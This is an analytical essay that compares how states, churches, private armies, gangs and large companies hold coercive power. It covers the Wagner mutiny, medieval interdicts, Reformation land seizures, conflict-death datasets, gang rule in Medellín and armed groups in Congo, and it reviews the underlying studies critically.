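Russia's Wagner Group, run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a more recent private army. It fought for Russia in Ukraine and sold protection to governments in Africa, although Russian law bans private military companies. From mid-2022 it recruited an estimated 40,000 men from Russian prisons, which it could do only with the state's permission. It lost access to the prisons in February 2023. In June the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have taken most of Prigozhin's soldiers from him.

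He rebelled on 23 June. His men occupied an army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down a command plane and at least one helicopter. They turned back after about a day, under a deal that the president of Belarus had negotiated.

Three days later President Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner, and that its pay and bonuses came to 86.262 billion roubles, nearly a billion dollars, between May 2022 and May 2023 (Interfax, *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*). Putin had an obvious motive to belittle Prigozhin. The law professor Jenny Maddocks noted in the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) that his figures began only in 2022, when Wagner was about eight years old. Wagner also had income from Prigozhin's other businesses and from foreign governments, including a reported 10 million dollars a month from Mali.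 She thought the mutiny was good evidence that Wagner could act on its own.

The state then broke up Wagner without a battle. Its fighters could sign with the defence ministry, go home or move to Belarus, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. *Putin’s New Frontier* (Notte, 2025) describes how the ministry took over Wagner's African business one client at a time, while Prigozhin toured the same governments to try to keep it. In Syria his men had to sign new contracts or leave, and in Libya a Russian delegation told General Khalifa Haftar on 22 August, the day before the crash, that the ministry was now in charge. Many of the fighters joined a new force called Africa Corps, which answers to the army. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, describes the change in *What does the Wagner Group’s exit from Mali mean for Russian activity* (2025) as a likely attempt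 to keep Wagner's functions and drop its name.

The one exception was the Central African Republic, where the fighters never signed with the ministry and were still operating as Wagner in mid-2025. Notte thought it was unclear how long they could hold out.

Wagner's mutiny in June 2023 is weak evidence of who would have won a fight, because most regular units neither joined Prigozhin nor tried to stop him, and his reasons for turning back are still disputed. The next two years are better evidence. The Russian state's payments had not guaranteed Wagner's obedience, but Wagner could not keep most of its soldiers once the state stopped paying them and offered them other contracts.

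### Which church punishments needed soldiers

The medieval Church had a different kind of power, which Mann would call ideological. Excommunication barred a person from the sacraments and, in its severe form, from the company of other Christians. A merchant whose customers all believed in excommunication could lose his living without anyone using force against him. An interdict suspended most church services across a whole territory, in the hope that frightened subjects would put pressure on their ruler.

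| Sanction | What it did | Who had to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Excommunication | Cut a person off from sacraments and society | Priests and neighbours; in England, the sheriff could also jail people who ignored it for 40 days |
| Interdict | Stopped most services in a territory | Local clergy, if they obeyed the pope rather than the king |
| Church courts | Judged clergy and cases about marriage, wills and tithes | Bishops, who had some prisons of their own, and royal officers when people refused to comply |
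| Handing over heretics | Usually led to death by burning | The secular ruler's officers |
| Rule of papal territory | Taxed, judged and punished, as any prince did | The pope's own and hired troops, often with foreign help |

The first two could work without soldiers, but against kings they worked best when someone else had an army ready. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated Henry IV, the German king and future emperor, and released his subjects from their oaths. German princes who already wanted to be rid of Henry told him that he would lose his throne unless the pope absolved him within a year, so he went to Canossa and stood in the snow to seek absolution. Gregory excommunicated him again in 1080, but by then Henry was stronger in Germany, and he marched on Rome and installed a rival pope. Gregory died in exile in 1085.

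King John of England held out against a papal interdict for five years, confiscating church property. He submitted in 1213, when the king of France was preparing to invade England with the pope's approval.

The church openly depended on rulers to punish heresy. Canon law forbade clergy to shed blood, so church judges handed condemned heretics to secular officials for execution. A church council in 1215 told rulers to clear their lands of heretics, and said that if a ruler refused, the pope could give his lands to other Catholics. Someone still had to conquer those lands, and in southern France knights from the north did most of the fighting.

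Popes commanded force as princes did only in central Italy, and even there they relied on allies. The Frankish king Pepin conquered the territory and gave it to the papacy in 756. In 1870 a French garrison was protecting what remained of it. France called the troops home to fight Prussia, and the Italian army took Rome within weeks.

### Bishops for sale, in a sense

Kings and popes also fought over the right to choose bishops, who controlled land, revenue and local loyalty. Treaties called concordats settled the dispute, at least on paper, for England and France in 1107 and for the Holy Roman Empire, at Worms, in 1122. Under these treaties the Church nominated bishops, but the ruler could reject a nominee and kept the diocese's income while the post was empty. *From Investiture to Worms* (Bueno de Mesquita and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) argues that these terms gave kings more power where the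 Church was rich.

Suppose the Church's punishments for rejecting a bishop cost a king the equivalent of 100 pounds a year. If he leaves a diocese worth 1,000 pounds vacant, he still gains 900 and the Church loses 1,000. If he leaves one worth 50 pounds vacant, he loses 50. So the Church has more reason to nominate somebody the king likes in the rich diocese. The article's formal model gives the same result when the two sides bargain repeatedly. Henry II of England seems to have behaved this way, putting loyalists into rich dioceses such as Norwich and bothering less about Chichester and Hereford.

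To test this, the article codes bishops from 325 to 1309 as aligned with either the Church or the lay ruler, based on their earlier careers. A former abbot, for example, is coded as aligned with the Church, and a former royal chancellor with the king. It then compares the bishops' alignment in rich and poor dioceses, with and without a concordat in force. One measure of wealth is whether a diocese lay on a trade route before the concordats.

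| | Church-aligned bishops, no concordat in force | Church-aligned bishops, concordat in force |
|---|---|---|
| Diocese off the trade routes | 82% | 79% |
| Diocese on a trade route | 79% | 64% |

The gap widened from 3 points to 15. After controls for place, period and the routes of crusading armies, one of the main estimates is that a concordat raised the likelihood that a bishop was the ruler's man by 14 percentage points more in trading dioceses than in others. The article reports 25 such estimates, using five measures of wealth and five sets of controls. Of these, 23 have the predicted sign, and 13 of those are statistically significant at the 10% level. A separate test of whether towns grew faster where the ruler's side was stronger found no significant effect.

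Only 1,580 of the 6,947 bishops had biographies detailed enough to code. The article also gives a total of 427 dioceses, but it reports 292 that had a concordat at some point and 181 that never did, which add up to 473.

*Getting the Context Right in Quantitative Historical Analysis* (Møller and Skaaning 2024) argues that the study has the history backwards. Kings and emperors had chosen bishops for centuries before the quarrel, and between 955 and 1057 emperors appointed twelve of twenty-five popes. On this view, the Concordat of Worms took power away from the emperor and left him only a veto. In northern Italy and southern France, which the study counts as covered by the concordats, kings had almost no say over bishops for a century or more. News also travelled slowly. Anselm, one of the best-connected churchmen in Europe, became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1093 without knowing that the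 pope had banned kings from appointing bishops 18 years earlier.

Bueno de Mesquita and Bueno de Mesquita have a partial defence, since they claim only that rulers gained in rich dioceses *relative to* poor ones, which could be true even if rulers lost influence everywhere. The coding is a bigger problem. Møller and Skaaning point out that 11 of the 57 words used to classify a bishop as aligned with the ruler, such as "professor" and "doctor", indicate a university education. Medieval universities trained clergy, they spread after the concordats, and their graduates tended to get the important dioceses. This alone could produce a growing gap between rich and poor dioceses, and the controls for place and period would not remove it. Rerunning the analysis without those 11 words would be a useful check. Until someone does that, the study is weak evidence that rulers gained control of bishops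 in rich dioceses.

### What princes took in the Reformation

The evidence from the sixteenth century is stronger. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, start from the idea that rulers had long given the Catholic Church land, tax exemptions and a share of power in return for legitimacy. After Martin Luther published his attack on Church practices in 1517, German princes could get religious approval from Protestants instead. This competition should have let the princes give up less in return.

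A study of more than 2,200 German towns counts the monasteries open within 25 kilometres of each town in every year. Before 1517, when the Reformation began, the average barely changed, both in areas that would turn Protestant and in those that would stay Catholic. By 1600 it had fallen by more than two-thirds near the Protestant towns and by much less near the Catholic ones. Protestant theologians first proposed spending the monasteries' wealth on pastors, schools and the poor. But in 16 of 18 Protestant territories there is evidence that rulers took a good deal of it for themselves. In Hesse, the ruler got 40% of the monastic wealth, and by 1565 monastery lands supplied a seventh of the state's revenue.

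The study also compares the careers of 2,385 graduates, some from universities that became Protestant and others from universities that stayed Catholic. Before the Reformation, about 57% of graduates took a first job in the Church. Afterwards, that share fell by 12.6 percentage points more at the Protestant universities than at the Catholic ones (the notes to one graph give 11). Jobs in administration rose by about 5 points at the Protestant universities, from a base of around 10%, though chance could explain that result. Across Germany, new building shifted from churches to palaces and government offices.

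Princes did not become Protestant at random, and greedy ones may have converted sooner. Cantoni and colleagues partly address this by looking at territories where an unexpected change of ruler brought in the new religion, and they find the same pattern. Some of the fall in church jobs must also come from Protestant doctrine, which needs fewer priests, but the seizure of land and income is harder to attribute to other causes.

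The Church sued in the Holy Roman Empire's highest court to recover monasteries that Protestant princes had seized, but the court needed the emperor or friendly princes to enforce its rulings. In 1530 Protestant princes formed a military alliance, partly to keep what they had taken. The emperor, Charles V, defeated them in 1547, but the settlement still effectively legalised the earlier seizures. Charles, though a devout Catholic, had himself taken over the Bishop of Utrecht's lands. Both he and the princes were able to take Church property because they had armies.

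### Clerics with and without an army today

In Iran and Afghanistan, religious leaders control the state's use of force. Under Iran's constitution, adopted after the 1979 revolution, a senior cleric, the Supreme Leader, commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. Women must follow clerical dress rules even if they don't believe in them, because police can arrest women who disobey. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and the government used its security forces to suppress the protests that followed.

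The Taliban were a religious movement with an army, and they gained power over Afghanistan by fighting. They took Kabul in August 2021 and became the country's government in practice. Their leader, the cleric Hibatullah Akhundzada, has ruled by decree since. A 2024 law lets morality inspectors detain people for up to three days.

Persuasion can also raise an army quickly. When the armed group Islamic State was advancing on Baghdad in June 2014, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, who held no office in the Iraqi government, called on Iraqis to defend the country. Tens of thousands volunteered, but Sistani did not command them afterwards. Many joined militias that had their own commanders, and in 2016 parliament made the militias part of the state's forces, at least formally.

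The Vatican now has very little force of its own. A 1929 treaty with Italy gave the pope a state of less than half a square kilometre, and about 135 Swiss Guards protect him. He can still make binding rules inside its walls, and guidelines on AI for Vatican City's own offices took effect in January 2025. Everywhere else he has to persuade people. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of Vatican-sponsored principles that carries no penalties. In *Antiqua et nova*, published in January 2025, the Vatican insisted that humans remain responsible for what AI does. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, said he had chosen his name partly because of AI, recalling Leo XIII, who wrote about factory workers in 1891. A company that ignores these appeals loses nothing unless its staff, its customers or a government agrees with the pope.

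### Bodies that left few records

The examples above are all organisations that lasted long enough to be written about. The East India Company's papers belong to a British Library archive that fills about 14 kilometres of shelves. Companies that a king closed after three voyages left much less, as did sects that the Church destroyed. Historians know the Cathars, heretics in southern France, largely from the records of the inquisitors who questioned them. We therefore cannot tell from the surviving cases how often private bodies gained coercive power or how quickly most of them lost it, and these cases probably make such bodies look more durable than they usually were.

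A second bias works the other way, because a private body that keeps its force for long enough gets counted as a state. The Teutonic Order, a brotherhood of German knights under religious vows, conquered Prussia in the thirteenth century and ruled it for over 200 years. In 1525 its grand master became a Lutheran and turned what was left of its Prussian territory into a duchy for his own family. It is hard to say whether the Order lost its coercive power or only changed its name. If historians classify every private body that succeeds as a state, then non-state bodies always lose in the end by definition.

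A fairer test would start with everyone who held a trading charter or kept armed men in, say, 1650, and track what happened to each, including those who failed within five years.

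## Counting soldiers, money and territory

Nobody has compiled such a list for 1650. Several research institutes publish yearly figures on present-day military budgets, deaths in armed conflict and control of territory. These figures cover many places that historians have not written about yet, but each set leaves somebody out.

### What governments spend on their armies

Governments spent 2,887 billion dollars on their militaries in 2025, about 2.5% of world economic output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The United States spent 954 billion, a third of the total, and China spent an estimated 336 billion. Fifteen countries accounted for 80% of the total. Somalia, whose government is fighting the armed group al-Shabab for control of the country, spent 199 million, less than the United States spends in two hours.

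SIPRI estimates military spending from published budgets and other open sources. It counts pay, pensions, weapons, research and any paramilitary forces that it judges fit for military operations. It leaves out ordinary police, the only armed officials most people ever deal with. Its regional totals omit several heavily armed countries, including North Korea, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Russia classifies about 79% of its main defence budget, and Iran pays for some of its drones and missiles with oil money that never enters the official budget. SIPRI converts everything to dollars at market exchange rates, which makes armies look smaller in countries where soldiers earn little.

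American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because the government cut financial military aid to other countries. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending, so the fall does not mean that American forces got weaker.

SIPRI counts only states' military spending, which is the main problem with using its figures to compare states with everyone else. It leaves out what a drug cartel spends on weapons or a mining company spends on guards. The figures therefore show how unequal governments are, but not whether governments outspend their rivals. Other evidence suggests that they do, by a wide margin. Islamic State was one of the richest armed groups on record, and researchers at King's College London put its income in 2014, when it held several cities, at no more than 1.9 billion dollars, less than Nigeria's 2025 military budget of 2.1 billion.

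### Guards, police and guns

Private guards outnumber police officers in many countries. In 2011 the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated from data on 70 countries that security companies employed between 19.5 and 25.5 million people worldwide, more than all police forces together. The United States has about 1.2 million security guards and about 800,000 police officers and detectives, according to recent labour statistics.

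The guards are much less well armed. The Survey estimated that security companies held between 1.7 and 3.7 million guns, so at least four in five guards had none. It later estimated that in 2017 armies and police forces held about 156 million guns and civilians about 857 million, or 85% of the world's guns. Much as Locke would have expected, civilian gun owners don't govern anywhere as a group, because they don't act together.

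Head counts also don't show what each person may lawfully do. In most countries a guard can tell a shoplifter to leave, or hold him until the police arrive, but cannot search his flat or lock him up for the night. Most of a guard's power is delegated coercion. The counts leave out unlicensed guards, and there is no good way to classify police officers who guard shops on their days off.

### Who kills

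Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the yearly release of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP, 2026). The program sorts deaths by type of conflict. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) summarises the same data and separates deliberate killings of civilians by governments from those by other groups.

| Type of violence, 2025 | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting with a state on at least one side | about 153,000 | 63% |
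| Governments killing civilians | almost 5,900 | 2% |
| Other organised groups killing civilians | about 70,600 | 29% |
| Fighting between non-state groups, such as cartels | about 14,500 | 6% |

The war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounts for 94,700 of the deaths in the first row. Governments look surprisingly mild in the second and third rows, where they committed only about 8% of the deliberate killings of civilians.

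Much of this comes from a massacre by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, after it captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The massacre is also the main reason deliberate killings of civilians rose more than fivefold from 2024. The group is hard to classify as non-state because Sudan's government created it and paid it for years, until it turned on the army in 2023. The Uppsala program defines a government as whichever party controls the capital, so it counted the Taliban's killings as non-state until the Taliban took Kabul and as government killings afterward.

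The counting rules favour governments too. According to the *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), the program counts an actor only if it kills at least 25 civilians in a year, and leaves out people whom a government kills in its own custody. The data can therefore include civilians whom a rebel group shoots in a cellar, but not those whom a government shoots in a prison. *The uncounted dead* (2025) uses evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia to argue that the program also tends to record civilians killed by government shelling and air strikes as incidental deaths in battle, which puts them in the first row of the table.

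ACLED's dataset gives a different split, with non-state groups and mobs responsible for 59% of civilian deaths in 2025. ACLED had recorded just over 4,200 civilians killed by the Rapid Support Forces in the first eleven months of the year, and warned that the true number could be thousands higher. Because two careful teams differ this much about Sudan, the exact shares deserve little weight.

Even a perfect count of deaths would be a poor measure of coercive power, because a threat that works kills nobody. A country where everyone is too frightened of the secret police to protest adds almost no deaths to the count, while a government that is losing control may add thousands.

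### Who controls the territory

Researchers usually find out where threats work by asking experts. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, which a German foundation publishes every two years, covers 137 developing and post-communist countries and leaves out the long-established rich democracies. For one question, experts rate from 1 to 10 how much of a country the state's monopoly on force covers. QoG, a data archive in Gothenburg, reproduces this question.

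*Repression meets resistance* (Donner, Hartmann and Plate, 2026) reports that the state's monopoly on force has held steady in countries that stayed democratic and has grown slightly in autocracies. Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh, and Syria's new rulers brought armed militias into the national army. In Kyrgyzstan, the security services cracked down on organised crime and at the same time became better at repression.

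The foundation also publishes a broader "stateness" score, which is less useful here because it includes public services, access to citizenship and whether religious dogma interferes with the state (Our World in Data, *Stateness Index*, 2026). A theocracy would lose points for religious interference even if its police controlled every village.

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks its experts what percentage of its territory a state effectively controls. A percentage is easier to picture than a score out of ten, but land is a bad proxy for people. A government could lose half its territory with little effect if that half were desert, while losing 2% could do serious harm if it included the only port.

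Both projects depend on expert judgement. *The State and the Monopolization of Violence* (2026), a study of European castles between 1000 and 1700, claims that nobody had measured the monopoly on violence empirically before. That seems harsh, since the experts do know their countries, but an expert in the capital may not know, as the residents do, who settles disputes on a particular hillside.

### Living with gangs

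In 2020 the polling organisation Latinobarómetro asked between 1,000 and 1,200 people in each of 18 Latin American countries whether there were gangs or other armed groups where they lived. Those who said yes were then asked which of a list of things the groups did. Uribe, Lessing, Schouela and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, counted everyone who said the groups imposed order or kept robberies down. These people made up 14% of all respondents, ranging from 5% to 26% by country. That share of the whole population is 77 to 101 million people, or 67 to 90 million after correcting for samples that may not match the census.

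Everyone in this total lives with some gang rule, but not all of them are governed by a gang. The total includes families who need a gang's permission to have visitors, and also people in ordinary neighbourhoods where a small gang forbids robbery near its drug corner to keep the police away. The question was also ambiguous. It asked about "your municipality or neighborhood", so someone in a big city might have answered for the whole city. But answers varied a good deal within each city, which suggests that most people answered about their own streets.

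On balance, the survey probably counted too few people. Interviewers had trouble getting into gang areas in El Salvador. In Central America, respondents seem to have thought they could pick only one activity, so anyone who chose "extortion" could not also report that the gang kept order. A 2023 survey in Colombia, with a question specifically about people's own neighbourhoods, found 15%, compared with 9% in Latinobarómetro. In the same 2023 survey, 14% said that they personally had to obey a criminal group's rules.

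Uribe and colleagues found that gangs tend to govern where the state is more present, not where it is absent. They compared places where gangs govern with places where gangs are present but don't govern. People in the first group had more confidence in the government and thought the police less corrupt, and their districts had more state institutions such as police stations and schools. Gangs may keep order because the state is nearby, since a quiet street attracts fewer police, and a study in Medellín supports this explanation. But richer areas may simply attract both gang rule and state institutions, and the survey data cannot show which explanation is right.

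State forces can usually enter these areas when they want to. The gangs have a great deal of power over their neighbours but much less over the state, which often tolerates them. El Salvador's government stopped tolerating them in 2022. It has since jailed more than 80,000 people under emergency powers, many of them without trial, and largely dismantled the gangs. The 2020 figures are therefore badly out of date for that country, and probably for Ecuador, where gang violence has risen sharply since.

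### Are large firms bigger than countries?

None of these figures covers ordinary companies. People who think companies rival states usually rely on a different number. Around 2000, campaigners began to say that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. They had ranked companies by sales and countries by gross domestic product (GDP).

De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, objected that company sales and countries' GDP cannot go in one list. GDP is the sum of the value each producer adds. Suppose a miller grows his own wheat, buys nothing, and sells flour for 60 to a bakery, which buys nothing else and sells its bread for 100. The miller adds 60 and the bakery adds 40, so GDP records 100. Their sales total 160, so ranking companies by sales counts the flour twice, once when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread.

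De Grauwe and Camerman therefore estimated each company's value added, which is the sum of its wages, depreciation and pre-tax profits. For five large carmakers and oil companies, this came to about 25% of sales. They applied that share to all industrial firms and 35% to service firms. In the resulting ranking of countries and companies, only 37 of the top 100 were companies, and only Walmart and Exxon were in the top 50. The 50 largest companies together produced 4.5% as much as the 50 largest countries.

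The correction is right in principle, but the flat percentages are crude. Walmart kept only about 22 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods, so it cannot have added 35 cents of value. With a more realistic figure, Walmart drops out of the top 50. The paper also says the American economy was 200 times the size of the largest company, but its table gives a ratio of 146.

Enron, an energy company, ranked 77th, ahead of Croatia. It had filed for bankruptcy after an accounting scandal the month before the paper came out. Only about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 were still at the top in 2000, which De Grauwe and Camerman took as a sign that corporate power does not last. Countries also break up, as the Soviet Union did, but rarely for reasons like Enron's.

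Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2017), in *States versus Corporations*, accepted the point about double counting but still thought the comparison worth making. They argued that researchers should not assume firms are subordinate, because states and firms depend on each other and either can dominate. Since a government controls only part of its country's GDP, they compared government revenue with company revenue, as rough equivalents of a budget. In 2016, 71 of the 100 largest revenues belonged to companies. The nine largest all belonged to governments, but Walmart's, at 482 billion dollars, exceeded Spain's, at 461 billion.

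Babic and colleagues called this a "crude proxy" for power, and it has two serious flaws. First, more than a dozen of the 71 companies belonged to governments, including State Grid, a Chinese electricity company that ranked 13th, and these firms can hardly count as rivals of the states that own them. Second, Spain's revenue of 461 billion is evidence of coercive power, because most of it came from people who would have faced fines or prison if they had refused to pay, but Walmart's 482 billion is not, because its shoppers could have gone to another shop.

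### Nvidia and the US government

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, is a harder case than Walmart because so much of its revenue is profit. Xinhua reported in November 2026, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that the company took in 115.8 billion dollars in one quarter and had a net income of 65.3 billion. The US government collected about 5.2 trillion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, an average of about 1.3 trillion per quarter. The periods do not match exactly, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the scale.

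| | Billion dollars per quarter | Nvidia's revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | about 1,300 | 9% |
| US military spending, 2025 | 239 | 49% |
| Nvidia's revenue | 115.8 | |
| Nvidia's net income | 65.3 | |

At this rate Nvidia would earn 261 billion dollars in a year. Only the United States and China spend more on their armed forces. Russia, which is at war, spends an estimated 190 billion.

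De Grauwe and Camerman's objection to the claim that some companies are now as large as countries is weaker for Nvidia than it was for carmakers such as General Motors. If Nvidia's value added were 25% of its sales, it would be 29 billion dollars a quarter, which is less than half of its profit. Value added includes wages and taxes on profit as well as profit itself, so the true figure is probably above 65 billion, unless a large part of the profit came from gains on investments. At that rate, Nvidia's value added over a year would be close to the GDP of Greece.

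With this much money, Nvidia can outbid nearly any government for engineers, pay for years of lawsuits and lobbying, and invest in its own customers. Ministers who want a data centre in their country will listen to it. All of this is wealth or structural power, which can be enough to win a dispute over a tax or a regulation.

Turning the money into force is much harder. An F-35 fighter costs very roughly $100 million, so one quarter's profit would pay for about 650, more planes than most air forces have in total. But only governments that the United States approves can buy F-35s. A company that tried to recruit an army would need a country willing to host the army, and that country would have good reason to disarm it. The East India Company and Wagner could raise troops because states backed them.

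The most serious threat Nvidia could make is to stop supplying customers who have no good alternative, though the US government decides which foreign buyers may have Nvidia's best chips. The size of that threat depends on how long a customer would need to find another supplier, which can't be worked out from Nvidia's total revenue. Nvidia's profit over about seven hours equals Somalia's annual military budget, but the company has no power to arrest anyone, while a Somali police officer can arrest an Nvidia executive in Mogadishu.

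## Field and laboratory studies of how force becomes concentrated

Yearly figures show who holds force now, but not how they came to hold it. For example, armed groups are often found near mines, but this may be because the mines attract them or because both are far from any police. To find out which, researchers need a change in a territory's value, or in the state's presence there, that happened for reasons unrelated to the people fighting over it. They have found such changes in eastern Congo and in the Colombian city of Medellín. Other researchers have set up small societies without police in a laboratory.

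### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Congo's government has had little control over much of the country's east since the 1990s, and some armed groups there look much like governments. One of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It had 2,028 AK-47s and 1,180 spears. It also had an anthem, took a census, charged a monthly poll tax, and set its 10% tax on business turnover to compete with the state's rate.

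Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when and where armed groups settle. His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private, and checked the answers against accounts from locals who knew the village's history well.

He then used two jumps in mineral prices. Coltan is a bulky ore used in electronics. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day and porters carry it out in sacks, so anyone with a roadblock can see it and tax it. In 2000 a rush for coltan, partly for Sony's PlayStation 2, pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The paper attributes the collapse to the console's failure, which seems wrong because the PlayStation 2 became the best-selling console ever, but the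 method only requires the cause to lie outside Congo. The price of gold rose up to sixfold by 2012 as investors sought a safe investment. Gold is harder to tax because a miner finds only ten grams on a good day and can hide it by swallowing it.

The study compares mining areas with each other and with areas that have neither mineral, before and after prices changed. It uses American prices because fighting in Congo could change local prices.

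| Change in the chance of each outcome, in percentage points | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the area | +14 | no clear effect |
| An armed group controls the mine | +5 | no clear effect |
| An armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +4 | no clear effect |
| An armed group controls the nearby village | no clear effect | +8 |
| An armed group provides security in the village | no clear effect | +10 |
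| An armed group runs a tax office in the village | −3 | +5 |

These figures are converted from the paper's estimates, which are per unit of the logarithm of price. The paper treats some of those estimates as the effect of a doubling in price, which overstates that effect by about 40% if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

When coltan became valuable, armed groups fought over the mines and settled there, mostly near airstrips, because coltan is transported by plane. When gold became valuable, they couldn't tax the gold itself, so they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mine, and taxed people and markets there. Olson had explained why a bandit might settle down, and Sánchez de la Sierra adds that bandits settle where they can see something to tax.

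Villages under local militias, or under Congolese soldiers running their own rackets, did better on an index of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving in, but villages under groups from outside the area did not. A 2003 peace deal that made many militias leave provided a check on the militia result. By that estimate, having a militia raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations, but nearly all of the increase came from people moving in, and cattle purchases hardly changed. People may have moved there for safety without getting richer.

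The main weakness is that the data rely on villagers' memories of events up to two decades old. Congo also supplied about 12% of the world's coltan in 2000, so its wars could have affected the world price a little, though the coltan results hold up when the analysis covers only 1999 to 2001. On balance, the evidence is strong that armed groups respond to what they can tax, but much weaker on whether anyone benefits from their rule.

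Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied a military operation in Congo that stopped rebels from taxing villages. An earlier version, *On the Ends of the State*, explains that the researchers used the operation's timing and choice of targets to isolate its effect. The rebels began to plunder the villages they could no longer tax. Where the government negotiated instead, the researchers saw no such plunder, but bargaining with rebels damaged the state's legitimacy.

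### Whom people call in Medellín

Medellín is much richer, with a professional city government and about as many police officers per person as Los Angeles. Nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood also has a *combo*, a gang that typically pays salaries to 15 to 40 members and sells drugs on a few blocks. Many combos also settle quarrels and punish thieves. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019. They asked how often the state and the gang stepped in when each of 17 common problems arose, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

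| | State | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy neighbours | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| A robbery at home or in the street | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Someone refuses to pay a household a big debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Average of all 17 problems | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| How easy to contact (1 = very) | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| How fast (1 = very) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| How much people trust it (1 = very much) | 0.57 | 0.36 |

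People trusted the state more but thought the gang acted faster, and in 31% of neighbourhoods they rated the gang as more responsive than the state. Only 46% of people agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang.

Businesses that paid the gang's weekly fee typically paid about two dollars, or 3% of profits. City taxes took about 6% of profits, and 54% of businesses complained that these were too high, compared with 27% for the gang's fee. The fee still wasn't voluntary, since about half of respondents expected threats or an assault if someone refused to pay. The rest thought the gang would only stop protecting them.

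### What gangs did near police stations

Several gang leaders told the researchers that they kept order so that the police would have no reason to visit and disturb the drug trade. One member said, "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us". This suggests that gangs govern more when the state comes closer. Under the usual theory, that gangs govern where the state does not, they would govern less.

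Blattman and colleagues wrote a model that allows for both. Let *s* be the amount of protection the state supplies on a block and *g* the amount the gang supplies. Residents will pay the gang *a* − *βg* − *γs* for each unit, so the price falls as either supplies more. If a unit costs the gang *c*, it maximizes profit by supplying (*a* − *c* − *γs*)/2*β*. Each extra unit from the state reduces the gang's supply by *γ*/2*β*, as the usual theory predicts.

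Suppose the gang can also earn up to *π* from drugs, and that it keeps a larger share of this when it governs more and a smaller share when the state does. For each extra unit of governance the state provides, the gang then changes its own by (*λπ* − *γ*)/(2*β* − *δπ*). Here *λ* is how much a stronger state raises the value of the gang's efforts to protect its drug money, and *δ*, normally negative, is how quickly those efforts bring diminishing returns. If *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.1 and *δ* = −0.1, the gang cuts its governance by 0.25 when there is no drug money and increases it by about 0.17 when *π* is 10. In the simplest version of the model, *λ* is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state, which would help explain why gangs leave rich districts alone.

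To test this, the study uses Medellín's 1987 division of its 6 districts into 16, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. Some blocks therefore ended up farther from their district's headquarters than blocks across the new border were from theirs. Over the following decades the city more than doubled its police per resident and raised security spending per person about twentyfold. The study compares about 570 pairs of nearby blocks, whose distances to their headquarters typically differed by 400 metres.

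Residents of blocks 400 metres closer to the state reported 24% more gang governance and said the gang was 18% easier and quicker to reach. They rated the state's governance only 11% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The gangs' response was strongest in places the researchers predicted would be close to profitable drug markets, and roughly zero in places far from them. The gang leaders said that governing made residents loyal, but they seem to have been wrong about this. Near drug markets, residents of the blocks closer to the state thought less of both the gang and the state.

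The study has no block-level data on gangs before 2019, so its results depend on the assumption that officials did not draw the new borders around gang territory. A bigger problem for the general question is that most gangs' territories crossed the borders, so the comparison is mostly between two parts of one gang's territory. If a gang moved its lookouts from the far side to the near side, the study would find more gang rule close to the state even if the total had not changed.

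### Forty neighbourhoods get their own official

The city also ran a randomised experiment, which Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped design and described in *State-Building in the City* (2026). Officials picked 80 areas of 1,000 to 3,000 people each, and 40 of these, chosen at random, got extra attention for 20 months from April 2018. Each of the 40 got its own full-time city liaison, whereas one liaison normally covers about 540 blocks. Each also got a street festival with staff from every agency, regular meetings with officials, and a task force to deal with complaints. The programme cost about 27,500 dollars per area and included no extra police.

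On average, residents barely noticed, and their views of the state's legitimacy and its help with security did not improve, either in absolute terms or relative to their views of the gang. Blattman and colleagues also found no decrease in gang rule.

The averages combined two different patterns. Where the state was already relatively strong, its legitimacy rose by about 10%, and reported crimes and emergency calls about disorder fell by 40%. Where gangs were relatively strong, residents reported *less* municipal activity than in similar areas without the programme, and officials seem to have kept fewer of their promises. The researchers had planned this comparison but expected the opposite result. Each half of the sample had about 20 treated areas and 20 comparison areas, and another trait of the areas could explain the difference, so the findings need repeating elsewhere.

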